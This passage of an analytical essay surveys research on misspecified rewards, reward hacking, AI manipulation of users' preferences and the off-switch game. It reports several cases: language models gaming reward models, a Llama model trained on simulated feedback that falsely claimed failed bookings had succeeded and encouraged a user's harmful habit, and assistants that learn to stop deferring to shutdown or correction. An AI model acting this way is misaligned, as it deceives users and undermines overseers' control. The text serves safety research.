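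These worst-case results show that some reward functions lead the learner badly astray, but not how common such functions are among real people. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) separate the worst case from the average one in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They also prove that, for any problem with continuous actions, any data and any assumed model, they can construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose true reward is far from the inferred one. To do so, they have to alter her behaviour at precisely the actions in the data, which they consider unlikely in practice.

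Their positive result bounds the average error. Let $\theta^*$ be the parameters of the true reward, $\hat\theta$ the inferred ones, $\pi^*$ the person's policy and $\tilde\pi$ the assumed one. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_s\!\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, \tilde\pi)\right]$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The bound requires both policies to be strongly log-concave in the reward parameters, with constant $c$. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, raising the reward for chocolate must never make her choose vanilla. Hong and colleagues describe a simple navigation problem that violates this condition, but they found that many natural biases satisfy it.

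In simulations, the researchers gave the person a false belief about how the environment works, made her short-sighted, or let her act while still learning the task. In each case, the error in the inferred reward grew gradually with the error in the assumed model of the person. The researchers then recorded 10 people playing the Lunar Lander game, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The inferred reward improved steadily as the assumed model came closer to a policy trained to imitate these players.

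This is encouraging, although in Lunar Lander the unknown reward was a single number, the position of the landing pad. The guarantee can also be too loose to be useful. For a short-sighted person, Hong and colleagues' bound on the divergence comes to 500 when there are five actions, rewards are at most 1, and the two discount rates are 0.99 and 0.98.

Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues assume a unique best-fitting reward, which most real problems lack. They add that the distance between parameters is a poor measure of how much two rewards differ, since two tiny rewards with opposite signs are close together but rank all policies in opposite orders. These objections seem right, but both findings can still hold in different settings. An assistant that chooses among a few well-separated goals is closer to Hong and colleagues' experiments, and one that must infer an open-ended reward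 is closer to the worst case. Restricting the list of possible rewards therefore helps, as Skalse and Abate accept, but only if the list includes the true reward.

### Choosing the best score selects for error

Maximising an inferred reward makes its existing errors matter more. Suppose an assistant drafts ten equally good versions of a function, and a reward model scores each with an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scores are right on average, but the highest score is on average 1.54 too high. With 100 drafts, it is on average 2.51 too high, although the drafts are no better.

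If the drafts differ in quality, choosing the highest score still helps. Suppose their true quality varies as much as the errors do. The best-scored of 100 drafts then scores about 3.55 above average, half of it from quality and half from error. This noise makes the assistant overestimate the draft it chooses, but that draft is still much better than a random one.

The optimism does harm when the assistant compares its best draft with leaving the work to the person. Suppose leaving it to her is worth 7, the assistant knows this, and every draft is truly worth 6. A single draft scores 6 on average, so an assistant that writes only one will usually leave the work to her. The best of ten drafts scores 7.54 on average and the best of 100 scores 8.51, so an assistant that writes many drafts will usually finish the task itself and leave her worse off by 1. It could correct for this by lowering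 the best draft's score, but only if it knew how large its errors were.

Errors may also be unevenly spread. Suppose a reward model scores 999 out of 1,000 equally common kinds of draft perfectly and overrates the remaining kind by 10. Its average error on the training data is only 0.01. However, an assistant that maximises this score may write only the overrated kind, and then every draft has an error of 10. A low error on the training data therefore does not guarantee good behaviour after optimisation.

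In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski, Bai and colleagues measured how often optimising a wrong reward backfires. (Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.) They generated small artificial environments, such as grids and trees, drew a true reward at random, and mixed in varying amounts of a second random reward to make the wrong one. They then optimised the wrong reward with increasing force. This backfired in 19.3% of experiments, with the true reward first rising and then falling. The rate may be different for rewards that designers infer from people, which may go wrong in less random ways.

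### What happens to things the reward leaves out?

A reward can also be wrong because it omits something. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a person who cares about $L$ attributes of the world, while the robot's reward mentions only $J$ of them, with $J < L$. They assume that

- more of any attribute is always better for the person;
- a shared constraint limits all the attributes, so that more of one uses up room that another could have had;
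- each attribute has a minimum;
- the robot's reward rises with every attribute it mentions, and the robot eventually gets as much of that reward as possible.

Under these assumptions, if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed room to raise an attribute included in its reward, and score higher, so the state would not be final.

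Their example is a recommender system whose designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The designer's utility is the sum of the four. Each has a minimum of 0, and the sum of their squares may not exceed 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 and the other two at 7, for a total of 16. A system rewarded only for revenue and engagement can at first improve the total, which reaches its maximum of 20 when all four are at 5. But the system can still increase its own reward, so it continues until revenue and engagement are both about 7.1 and the other two are 0. The total is then about 14.1, less than at the start.

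Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give two conditions under which the loss has no limit. First, pushing any attribute far enough must lead to a state that is impossible or bad for the person. Diminishing returns can produce this condition. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. They note that without these conditions, driving an attribute to its minimum may not be a mistake.

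For a coding assistant, the attribute omitted from the reward could be the person's share of the decisions. If the reward counts only working code and speed, and every decision she makes herself takes time, the assistant scores highest when she makes none. The assistant is rewarded for taking a decision from her only when leaving it to her would slow the work or make the code worse. Her share can't fall below zero, so the harm is limited to whatever deciding was worth to her.

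### Reward models of language

Developers of language models have known about the problem for years. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of such cases, describes an early one from OpenAI, where a team accidentally over-optimised a GPT model against a reward model for positive sentiment. The reward model gave unusually high scores to descriptions of wedding parties, and the GPT model learned to steer every text towards a wedding party.

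Gao, Schulman and Hilton later studied the effect systematically. According to Karwowski and colleagues, the three used one "gold standard" reward in place of human judgement, trained other reward models on it, and optimised language models against these models. Performance on the gold standard first rose and then fell. The fall was gentler with larger reward models and more training data.

Recent work shows the same pattern. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), a reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers that contained apologies. The language model learned to exploit this and kept apologising until training collapsed. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that methods such as direct preference optimisation, which use no separate reward model, deteriorate in a similar way when the trained model moves far from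 its starting point. It also reports that reward models that write out their reasoning before scoring beat those that give only a score on validation tests, but that this advantage shrinks and often reverses when a language model is trained against them. A reward model's accuracy on a fixed test therefore doesn't reliably predict what happens when a language model optimises its score.

None of these cases is an override, since an assistant that apologises too much is only annoying. But the same process would produce overrides if annotators slightly overrated answers that look complete. Training would then favour completeness far more than the annotators wanted, including where the person had a choice to make.

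### Do the standard remedies work?

The usual safeguard in RLHF is to penalise the assistant for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_0$, normally the model as it was before this stage of training. Training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[U] - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_x \pi(x) \log \frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}$$

where $U$ is the score from the reward model and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy multiplies the reference probability of each output $x$ by $e^{U(x)/\lambda}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1.

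In the earlier example, one draft in 1,000 is of a kind overrated by 10. If all other drafts score 0, the assistant will write the overrated kind 96% of the time with $\lambda = 1$, 13% with $\lambda = 2$, and 0.7% with $\lambda = 5$. A strong enough penalty therefore suppresses these overrated drafts, but it would suppress a draft that really was better by 10 just as much, because the formula does not distinguish a true gain from an error.

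Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the KL penalty can fail completely if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are not very rare. Suppose the reference policy produces errors above $t$ with probability $1/t^2$. An assistant that produces an error of 1,000 in one output out of 100 raises its average score by 10, at a KL divergence of about 0.08. If it instead produces an error of a million in one output out of 100,000, the average rises by the same 10, but the divergence is only about 0.00015. Some policies can therefore reach arbitrarily high average scores while staying almost identical to the reference policy and being no more useful.

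Kwa and colleagues show that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true value has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty leads to ever greater true value. They tested two open reward models, the larger with 7 billion parameters, on tens of thousands of texts, and the scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for texts with extreme scores. Using the highest-scoring one in 1% of outputs would have raised the average score by less than 0.03, at a divergence of about 13. This makes the catastrophic case look unlikely for those two models, and even where catastrophic policies exist, training may not find them. But they expect real errors to depend on quality, which also removes the guarantee of ever greater true value, and they conclude that the penalty alone can't explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

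A more basic limit is that the penalty can help preserve a habit of overriding people. It keeps the assistant close to the reference policy, which may already continue past the points where a person would want to decide. A model trained to reproduce finished programs, for example, may do this.

Another remedy is to train several reward models, called an ensemble, and use their average or lowest score. If five models make independent errors, averaging reduces the excess score of the best of 100 equally good drafts from 2.51 to 1.12. If half the variance of the errors is common to all five, the excess falls only to 1.94, and even an unlimited number of models would leave it at 1.77. Models trained on the same comparisons are likely to share many errors. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) cites a paper whose title states that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". An ensemble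 may not help when every model omits the same attribute. For example, five models that score only finished code can agree with each other even though they all leave out who made the decisions.

In inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues proposed in 2017, the assistant treats the reward a designer wrote down as evidence of what the designer wanted in the situations they had in mind. Suppose a designer tunes a coding assistant's reward on projects with made-up data. Rewards that protect real customer records and rewards that ignore them would produce the same good behaviour there, so all of them remain possible. When the assistant encounters real records, it can notice that these rewards rank its actions differently and choose an action that is acceptable under each. For this to work, the right reward must be among the candidates and the assistant needs a correct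 model of how designers choose rewards, so a misspecified human model is a problem here too. An assistant that is cautious about everything new may also do very little.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose giving the robot a new reward at regular intervals, based on the attributes that currently matter most to the person. Each step then improves her situation, provided that the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with how often she can intervene. If the robot can also hold constant every attribute the reward leaves out, frequent updates lead to the best possible state, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that holding them all constant is hard when there are many and they are unknown.

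The closest equivalent for language models is to retrain the reward model on fresh human feedback. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, this slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the one before. Retraining also relies on the person's feedback still reflecting what she wants after she has worked with the assistant for a while, and the assistant may have influenced that feedback.

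## Can the assistant raise its inferred reward by changing the person?

If the reward is estimated from what a person does or approves of, an assistant can raise it by doing better work or by changing the person. It might get her to accept more of its suggestions by making them tedious to reject. It might win her approval by hiding a failed test, without changing what she wants. Or it might change her preferences so that she wants something easier to provide. In each case the assistant alters the evidence from which its reward is inferred, whereas an assistant that over-optimises a fixed reward model exploits errors already in the model.

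Suppose a programmer wants thorough tests, works with an assistant for two sessions and rates each session from 0 to 10. The assistant is not very good at writing tests, so if it spends both sessions on them, she rates each session 5, for a total of 10. It could instead spend the first session persuading her that such a small project needs no tests. She finds this mildly annoying and rates the session 2. By the second session she no longer wants tests, so when the assistant writes code without them, she rates the session 10, for a total of 12. By her original standards, untested code is worth 0, so the total would be only 2.

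The assistant can learn to manipulate people without planning to, because reinforcement learning makes high-scoring attempts more likely regardless of what earned the score. The result also depends on how much later ratings count in training. If a rating in the second session counts $\gamma$ times as much as one in the first, persuasion scores higher than writing the tests when $2 + 10\gamma > 5 + 5\gamma$, or $\gamma > 0.6$. An assistant trained only on the current session's rating would write the tests.

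### Rigging the learning process

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn a reward function while maximising it. Its running example is a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a reward function. Banking is easier to succeed at, so becoming a banker gives a reward of 10 under the banker reward function, while becoming a doctor gives a reward of 1 under the doctor reward function. If the child knows that the mother will answer "banker" and the father "doctor", the child chooses a reward function by choosing which parent to ask.

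Let $h$ be everything that happens in an episode, and let $e(h)$ be the average of the possible reward functions, weighted by the probability the learning process gives each of them after $h$. Armstrong and colleagues call the process unriggable if

$$\sum_{h} P(h \mid h_m, \pi)\, e(h)$$

is the same for every policy $\pi$, whatever has happened so far ($h_m$). The agent then can't push the learning, on average, towards a reward it prefers. In the example, asking the mother gives the banker reward and asking the father gives the doctor reward, so the process is riggable.

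A stronger condition is that the agent cannot influence the process at all. There must be a fact about the environment $\mu$ that determines how likely each reward function $R$ is, and the agent only discovers it:

$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h)$$

If the parents always agree, the child's questions meet this condition, because asking either one reveals the same fact.

An unriggable process can still be open to manipulation. Armstrong and colleagues describe an agent that is about to play chess, where a coin toss will decide its colour. Normally the agent is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the two rewards so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins. Each reward function still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable, but the agent will make the swap because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

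A riggable process can also lead an agent to choose an action that is worse under every possible reward. Suppose asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 whichever career is right. The child who knows both answers will still ask her, because that brings a reward of 9 and asking the father would bring only 1. Yet asking the mother is the worse choice under both the banker reward and the doctor reward. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never makes this kind of sacrifice.

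An agent may also avoid asking. In a small grid world, the agent knew that both parents would say "doctor", but its reward stayed an even mixture of the two options until it actually asked. Taking the banker's money without asking had an expected reward of $\tfrac{1}{2}\times 10 - 0.1 = 4.9$, where 0.1 is the penalty for a step. Asking first would have left it with 0.7. The agent took the money, even though this was worth −0.1 under the reward it knew the parents would have named. A coding assistant with this flaw would avoid asking a question about tests because it could predict the answer.

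Armstrong and colleagues propose tying the reward to something the agent cannot affect, such as the instruction a person would have written if nobody had switched the agent on. In the grid world, an agent with this kind of reward went straight to the doctor's stethoscope. But they concede that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. This is awkward for anyone who wants an assistant that accepts correction, because the assistant can steer the programmer through the same channel she uses to correct it.

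An assistance game avoids this problem by assuming that what the person wants, $\theta$, is fixed before the game starts. The assistant's actions can then reveal $\theta$ but not change it. This protection holds for real people only if their $\theta$ is also fixed.

### Which of her preferences should count?

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) drop that assumption in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their model, $\theta_t$ describes the person's state of mind at step $t$, including preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the assistant's action affects both the next state of the world and the next $\theta$. Each $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta$, so the same person can judge the same action differently after $\theta$ changes.

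The main example is Bob, whom an AI system can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him certain content. Bob rates the first exposure at −100, but once he has changed, he rates each further exposure at +100. A system that adds up his ratings as he gives them breaks even after two exposures and gains from the third onwards, so over any longer period its best policy is to convert him.

One response is to choose which version of the person does the rating. The table applies the three obvious choices to the programmer. It assumes that after she changes her mind, she is grateful for the first session and would give it 10.

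| Whose ratings count | Objective | Writing tests | Persuading her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her initial self | $\sum_t R_{\theta_0}$ | 10 | 2 |
| Her current self at each step | $\sum_t R_{\theta_t}$ | 10 | 12 |
| Her final self | $\sum_t R_{\theta_H}$ | 10 | 20 |

Counting final preferences gives the assistant the most freedom to manipulate, because it ignores any objections people had beforehand. Carroll and colleagues compare this to standard RLHF, in which annotators judge an answer after it may already have flattered or misled them. Counting current preferences corresponds to recommender systems that maximise clicks over time, and it rewards the assistant for converting Bob.

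Serving a person's initial preferences has problems too, although it looks safest in the table. If Bob is a conspiracy theorist when the designers learn his reward, the system will try to keep him that way and will push him back if his views drift. Retraining may not help, since he will ask for more of the same. The assistant can also still influence the person. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though being one would not make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition urges him on until he becomes a poet, and he then dislikes that life at every step.

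Shortening the period over which the assistant maximises reward removes some incentives and creates others. It would protect Bob, but it would also lead a recommender to choose clickbait, which raises reward immediately and loses the user's trust only later. A recommender that plans further ahead might avoid it. Carroll and colleagues also consider forbidding any change in the person's preferences beyond what would have happened without the system. In most of their examples, doing nothing is the only policy that satisfies this rule.

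### Training on simulated approval

These arguments describe the best policy, which actual training might never find. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether it would, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training. In most tasks, Llama-3-8B-Instruct also played the users and rated the replies from 1 to 10; in one task, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini did both. In each round, the researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, and trained the model on both.

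The four kinds of conversation were therapy-like talk, booking a ticket or table, advice on a risky choice, and political questions. The model behaved almost entirely well at first, apart from some of its advice on risky choices, but learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds. In the booking task, the tool always failed and the user could not see the error. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to ask whether the user really wanted to travel. In the therapy task, it told a pharmacist with a gambling problem that taking medicines from work to sell was a clever plan.

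In those first runs, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour. Williams and colleagues then made only some of the therapy users susceptible, meaning that they gave high ratings to replies that encouraged a harmful habit. The model could read short notes on each user's character. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, it learned to encourage their habits while giving the rest appropriate advice. When the notes differed only in saying that susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue, the model learned to use colour preference to tell them apart.

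The assistant was less precise when both groups opened the conversation identically and it had to tell them apart by their later replies. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of conversations with other users. An assistant that is unsure whom it is talking to can therefore harm people even when doing so would not win their approval.

Two safeguards did not work well. Mixing in conventional safety data, up to 75% of the total, made little difference to the harmful behaviour. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data helped more. It stopped the false claims about bookings, but the assistant then learned to talk users out of booking. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no change after training. The harmful behaviour also appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

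Most of this is manipulation of approval, and the users' preferences never changed. The advice task is closest to the programmer's two sessions. Simulated users who took the risky action had a good experience and rated later replies more highly, so the model learned to leave out the dangers and make the action more likely. Williams and colleagues admit that this set-up and the booking tool that always fails are unrealistic. They trained over only one or two turns because training over longer conversations was unstable. The experiment is good evidence that models can learn such strategies when feedback rewards them, but because the users were simulated, it can't show how often real feedback rewards them.

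### Do real users approve?

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied real conversations with Claude.ai, the consumer chatbot of the AI company Anthropic, where two of the four authors work. They count an exchange as disempowering if it leads the user to form false beliefs, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act in ways that do not fit their values. A transcript seldom reveals a person's values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for each outcome, using language models to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025.

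Severe cases were rare. The most common kind of severe case, in which the assistant might severely distort someone's view of reality, made up 0.076% of conversations. Moderate or severe potential for any kind of disempowerment appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in fewer than 1% of those about software. In one pattern close to an override, the assistant wrote complete messages to partners or relatives, and people sent them word for word. Some regretted it at once, saying things like "it wasn't me". But these people had usually asked for a script, and Sharma and colleagues stress that deferring to someone is not in itself disempowering.

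To see whether users like such exchanges, the researchers examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. For all three kinds, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share was also above average where users had visibly adopted a false belief, but well below average where they had acted, or judged, against their own values. The researchers often identified these last cases by the user's regret, and people who regret a conversation are unlikely to rate it well, so the low share is less reassuring than it seems.

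Users rated whole conversations, so they may have liked the warmth or the speed, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more restrained reply. Still, a developer who trained directly on these ratings would reward the exchanges most likely to mislead people.

Anthropic's preference model, its equivalent of a reward model, did not show the same pattern as the raw ratings. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies, sampled 32 replies to each, and used a standard preference model to pick the best. Picking from more replies barely changed the share of disempowering ones. This suggests that the preference model neither caused the problem nor would have corrected it.

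### Can the formal proposals tell teaching from manipulation?

Some kinds of influence are the reason people use an assistant. Carroll and colleagues mention educational software and therapy chatbots, which are worth little if they don't change their users. Suppose the programmer initially thinks that tests are a waste of time. In the first session, the assistant shows her a bug that a test would have caught, and she gives it 2. In the second session she wants tests, the assistant writes a few, and she gives it 10. The numbers are the same as when it talked her out of testing, so no rule based only on these numbers can allow the lesson and forbid the manipulation.

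Under the remedy of Armstrong and colleagues, the reward is what she would have asked for without the assistant, so the assistant earns nothing by teaching her to want tests or by talking her out of them. A designer could instead define the reward as what she would want if she were well informed. That would favour teaching her to want tests, but only because the designer had already decided what being well informed means.

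Carroll and colleagues propose a rule that permits some influence. A policy $\pi$ is unambiguously desirable if every version of the person that the assistant could bring about rates it at least as highly as having no assistant:

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for all } \theta$$

Here $EU_\theta$ is the expected total reward under $\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of doing nothing. If the programmer's initial self values the lesson path at 2 and working alone at 4, the rule forbids the lesson, even if she would later be grateful for it. It would allow the lesson if she had welcomed it from the start. So the rule protects her from being talked out of her tests, but it also blocks any advice she would have to be persuaded to accept. It could also allow a flattering lie if every version of her enjoyed it and none of the reward functions penalized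 it.

Carroll and colleagues accept that the mathematical structure alone may not settle the matter, since the same numbers with a different story about Bob can make the influence seem welcome. They suggest letting reward functions assign value to the change from one set of preferences to another. The programmer could then give a high value to being convinced by a real bug and a low value to being worn down by repetition, much as the term $v$ represented the value she placed on making a choice herself.

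The assistant's training would then need a reliable record of how it changed her mind. In the booking task, Williams and colleagues gave their filter every failed tool call and an explicit instruction that hiding errors from the user was deception, but it still missed much of the subtler steering. User complaints can't replace such a record. Sharma and colleagues found users acting on false beliefs that the assistant had endorsed, and most of these users expressed continued belief and no regret.

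## Does uncertainty about the reward make the assistant defer?

An assistant that is unsure what a person wants has a reason to let her decide, because her decision is evidence of what she wants. In the off-switch game, a robot can act, wait for permission or switch itself off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that uncertainty about the person's reward gives the robot an incentive to wait, but the incentive can be very small and can disappear as the robot learns.

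### The value of waiting

Suppose a coding assistant has written a script that merges duplicate customer records, and is about to run it. Let $U$ be what running the script is worth to the programmer. She knows $U$, while the assistant has only a probability for each possible value. Switching off is worth 0. If the assistant runs the script without asking, it can expect $E[U]$. If it waits, a programmer who never makes mistakes will allow the script when $U$ is positive and stop it when $U$ is negative, so waiting is worth

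$$E[\max(U, 0)]$$

Since $\max(U,0)$ is never less than either $U$ or 0, waiting is at least as good as acting or switching off. Waiting is strictly better whenever the assistant thinks $U$ could be either positive or negative.

Let $U$ be $+10$ with probability $p$ and $-10$ otherwise. Acting is worth $20p - 10$, and waiting is worth $10p$. At $p = 0.6$, acting is worth 2 and waiting 6. The extra 4 comes from the 40% of cases in which she stops a script worth $-10$. At $p = 0.95$, acting is worth 9 and waiting 9.5, so the assistant still waits, but gains only 0.5 by doing so.

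The same thing happens with a bell-shaped belief. If the assistant's estimate of $U$ is 2 with a standard deviation of 10, waiting gains 3.1 over acting, but with a standard deviation of 1, it gains less than 0.01.

The argument depends on her stopping the script because it is bad for her. If lightning sometimes switched the assistant off, that would give it no information about $U$. Waiting would then be worth a weighted average of $E[U]$ and 0, which can't exceed the larger of the two. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot never gains by waiting for a person it models in this way, as a random part of its surroundings.

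### When the person makes mistakes

Now suppose the programmer makes the wrong decision with probability $e$, whether the script is good or bad. Waiting is worth

$$10p(1-e) - 10(1-p)e = 10(p - e)$$

This exceeds $20p - 10$ when $e < 1 - p$. At $p = 0.6$, the assistant waits for a programmer who is wrong up to 40% of the time. At $p = 0.95$, it waits only if she is wrong less than 5% of the time. (If $p$ is below 0.5, the assistant would rather switch itself off than act, and it waits when $e < p$.)

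The condition $e < 1-p$ also tells us whether a refusal would change the assistant's mind. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the script is good after she refuses it is

$$\frac{pe}{pe + (1-p)(1-e)}$$

which is below one half exactly when $e < 1 - p$. Take an assistant at $p = 0.95$ and a programmer who is wrong 10% of the time. After a refusal, the assistant would still think the script 68% likely to be good, so it sees no point in asking.

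An assistant is sometimes right not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear and the toddler cannot judge its driving, so offering the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

They used the Boltzmann model for mistakes, with a normally distributed belief. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, removed both restrictions. They showed that the robot's choice depends on only five numbers, whatever it believes and however the person errs: the probability $p$ that the action is good, the average gain $g$ when it is good, the average loss $\ell$ when it is bad, the probability $c_g$ that the person allows a good action, and the probability $c_b$ that she stops a bad one. Waiting is better than acting when

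$$(1-p)\,c_b\,\ell > p\,(1-c_g)\,g$$

The left side is the loss she would prevent by stopping bad actions, and the right side is the gain she would give up by stopping good ones.

So whether the assistant waits depends on $\ell$, the loss from a bad script, as well as on its confidence. At $p = 0.95$, if a bad script would destroy data and $\ell = 100$, the assistant will wait as long as the programmer is wrong no more than 34% of the time. If $\ell = 10$, that limit falls to 5%. The assistant therefore needs an accurate estimate of $\ell$. If its reward scores wrong code as 0, like the pass/fail test discussed earlier, then $\ell = 0$ and it never gains anything by waiting.

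If the programmer approves a bad script, the result is no worse than if the assistant had run it without asking. Waiting is therefore exactly as good as acting when she approves everything without reading it. Refusing a good script, however, loses its benefit. At $p = 0.95$ with gains and losses of 10, refusing 6% of good scripts is enough to make waiting worse than acting, even if she catches every bad one.

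All this assumes that asking the programmer has no downside. If waiting gains only half a point but interrupting her loses one, the assistant does better to act, even if she is infallible.

A designer might try to make the assistant defer more by making it less certain than the evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated this and found that the added uncertainty strengthens a robot's incentive to defer but makes it less useful. The robot was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the evidence. With more actions to choose from, it lost more value for the same increase in the incentive to defer.

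### Does deference survive learning?

In the off-switch game, the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this an important limitation, because a robot with another source might disable its switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) makes a related criticism of Wängberg and colleagues' version, in which the robot never learns the person's preferences.

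An assistant that does learn may stop deferring. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* argues that an uncertain AI system may not let people shut it down just because they know more than it does about its true objective. The system could do better by observing them until it has learned that objective, and would then have no further reason to defer. According to Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), MIRI, the organisation of the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, made this argument in reply to Stuart Russell's group at the University of California, Berkeley, where much of the work on assistance games began.

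The assistant can stop deferring after a single approval. Suppose it starts with probability $p = 0.6$ that running its merging script is better than not running it, and the programmer is wrong 10% of the time. It asks whether to run the script, and she says yes, which raises $p$ to 0.93. The next day it has an identical script to run. Her 10% error rate is now higher than $1 - p$, so the assistant runs the script without asking. If it did ask and she refused, $p$ would only fall back to 0.6 (assuming that her mistakes on the two days are independent), and the assistant would still favor running the script.

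*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) shows the same pattern in a more general model. A person gives an order at every step, and the robot may follow it or do something else. The paper compares a robot that always obeys with one that infers the person's reward from all her orders so far and takes the action that looks best under its average estimate. If the second robot's model of her is correct, it does at least as well on average at every step, and it does better unless her orders are always optimal. As it learns, it ends up following only her optimal orders. The worse her judgement, the more the robot eventually gains by disobeying, though it also learns more slowly because her orders are noisier evidence.

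A supporter of this approach could reasonably see nothing wrong with that. In the script example, acting on the second day is worth 8.6 to the programmer and waiting is worth 8.3, so a calibrated assistant that runs the script is correcting for mistakes she would rather not make. New kinds of decisions or changes in what she wants would also make the assistant uncertain again and give it a reason to ask.

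This is a good answer if the assistant's model of the person is right. But an off switch is most useful when the assistant is confident and wrong, and that is when the assistant has the least incentive to accept correction. It can't tell a well-founded 0.93 from a mistaken one, so it acts the same way in both cases.

The good answer also counts only outcomes. Suppose that making the decision herself is worth $v$ to her, as in the example of the two customer records. Waiting is then worth $10(p-e) + v$, and the assistant waits when

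$$e < 1 - p + \frac{v}{10}$$

With $v = 2$ and $e = 0.1$, the assistant waits even at $p = 1$, when it has nothing left to learn. This kind of deference has to come from what the reward includes or from a rule outside the reward, not from uncertainty.

### When the assistant knows things the person does not

The off-switch game also assumes that the person sees everything relevant that the robot sees. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) dropped this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* and found that an assistant may bypass a perfectly rational person even though both receive the same reward.

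In the paper's main example, a person wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has code that works with only one version, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

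If the assistant always asks, she must decide without knowing what kind of code it has. On version 1.0 the code is worth −1 on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0 it is worth 2 on average, so she agrees. The overall average is 1. The assistant can raise the average to 1.75 by running legacy code immediately and asking only about modern code. Under this policy, legacy code sometimes runs on version 2.0, where it fails harmlessly and loses 1.

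The assistant can fix this by telling her what it knows. If it says which kind of code it has, she will allow the two good combinations and refuse the two bad ones, for an average of 2, and waiting is best again. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if the assistant can pass on everything it has observed, at least one best policy has it always defer. A coding assistant can describe its code, so private information should matter less for it than in this game. But it may have read an entire codebase, and the programmer won't read a summary that contains everything it saw.

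Partial improvements in communication or information can make the assistant defer less. Garber and colleagues construct games in which giving the assistant one more possible message takes it from always waiting to almost never waiting. Giving the person more information can have the same effect. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always asks if she sees only the first digit of the version number, and the average is 1. If she sees the whole number, the best plan is for the assistant to run one kind of code immediately and ask only about the other, which gives an average of 1.33. She can then infer from being asked which kind of code it has, and she can use that because she knows the full version number. Similar reversals occur even when the person infers nothing from being asked.

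The reward is correct in these games, so a better reward model would not change the result. On average, the person also gets more of what she wants. The result is a problem from her point of view only if she wants a say in the decision, in which case the payoffs in the table are incomplete because they leave that out.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) questions two further assumptions. One is that the agent values learning. The case for waiting rests on a theorem that free information never has negative expected value. The theorem holds for an agent that maximises expected utility and expects to revise its beliefs by Bayes' rule. An agent that reasons differently might not value the information. This matters for language models because developers do not build them to satisfy either condition.

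The other assumption is that the agent will learn the person's actual preferences. An assistant may instead attribute her refusal to a misunderstanding, or to something she read that morning, and treat it as weak evidence of her preferences. In the script example, this has the same effect as a higher $e$.

### When the assistant is uncertain about the wrong things

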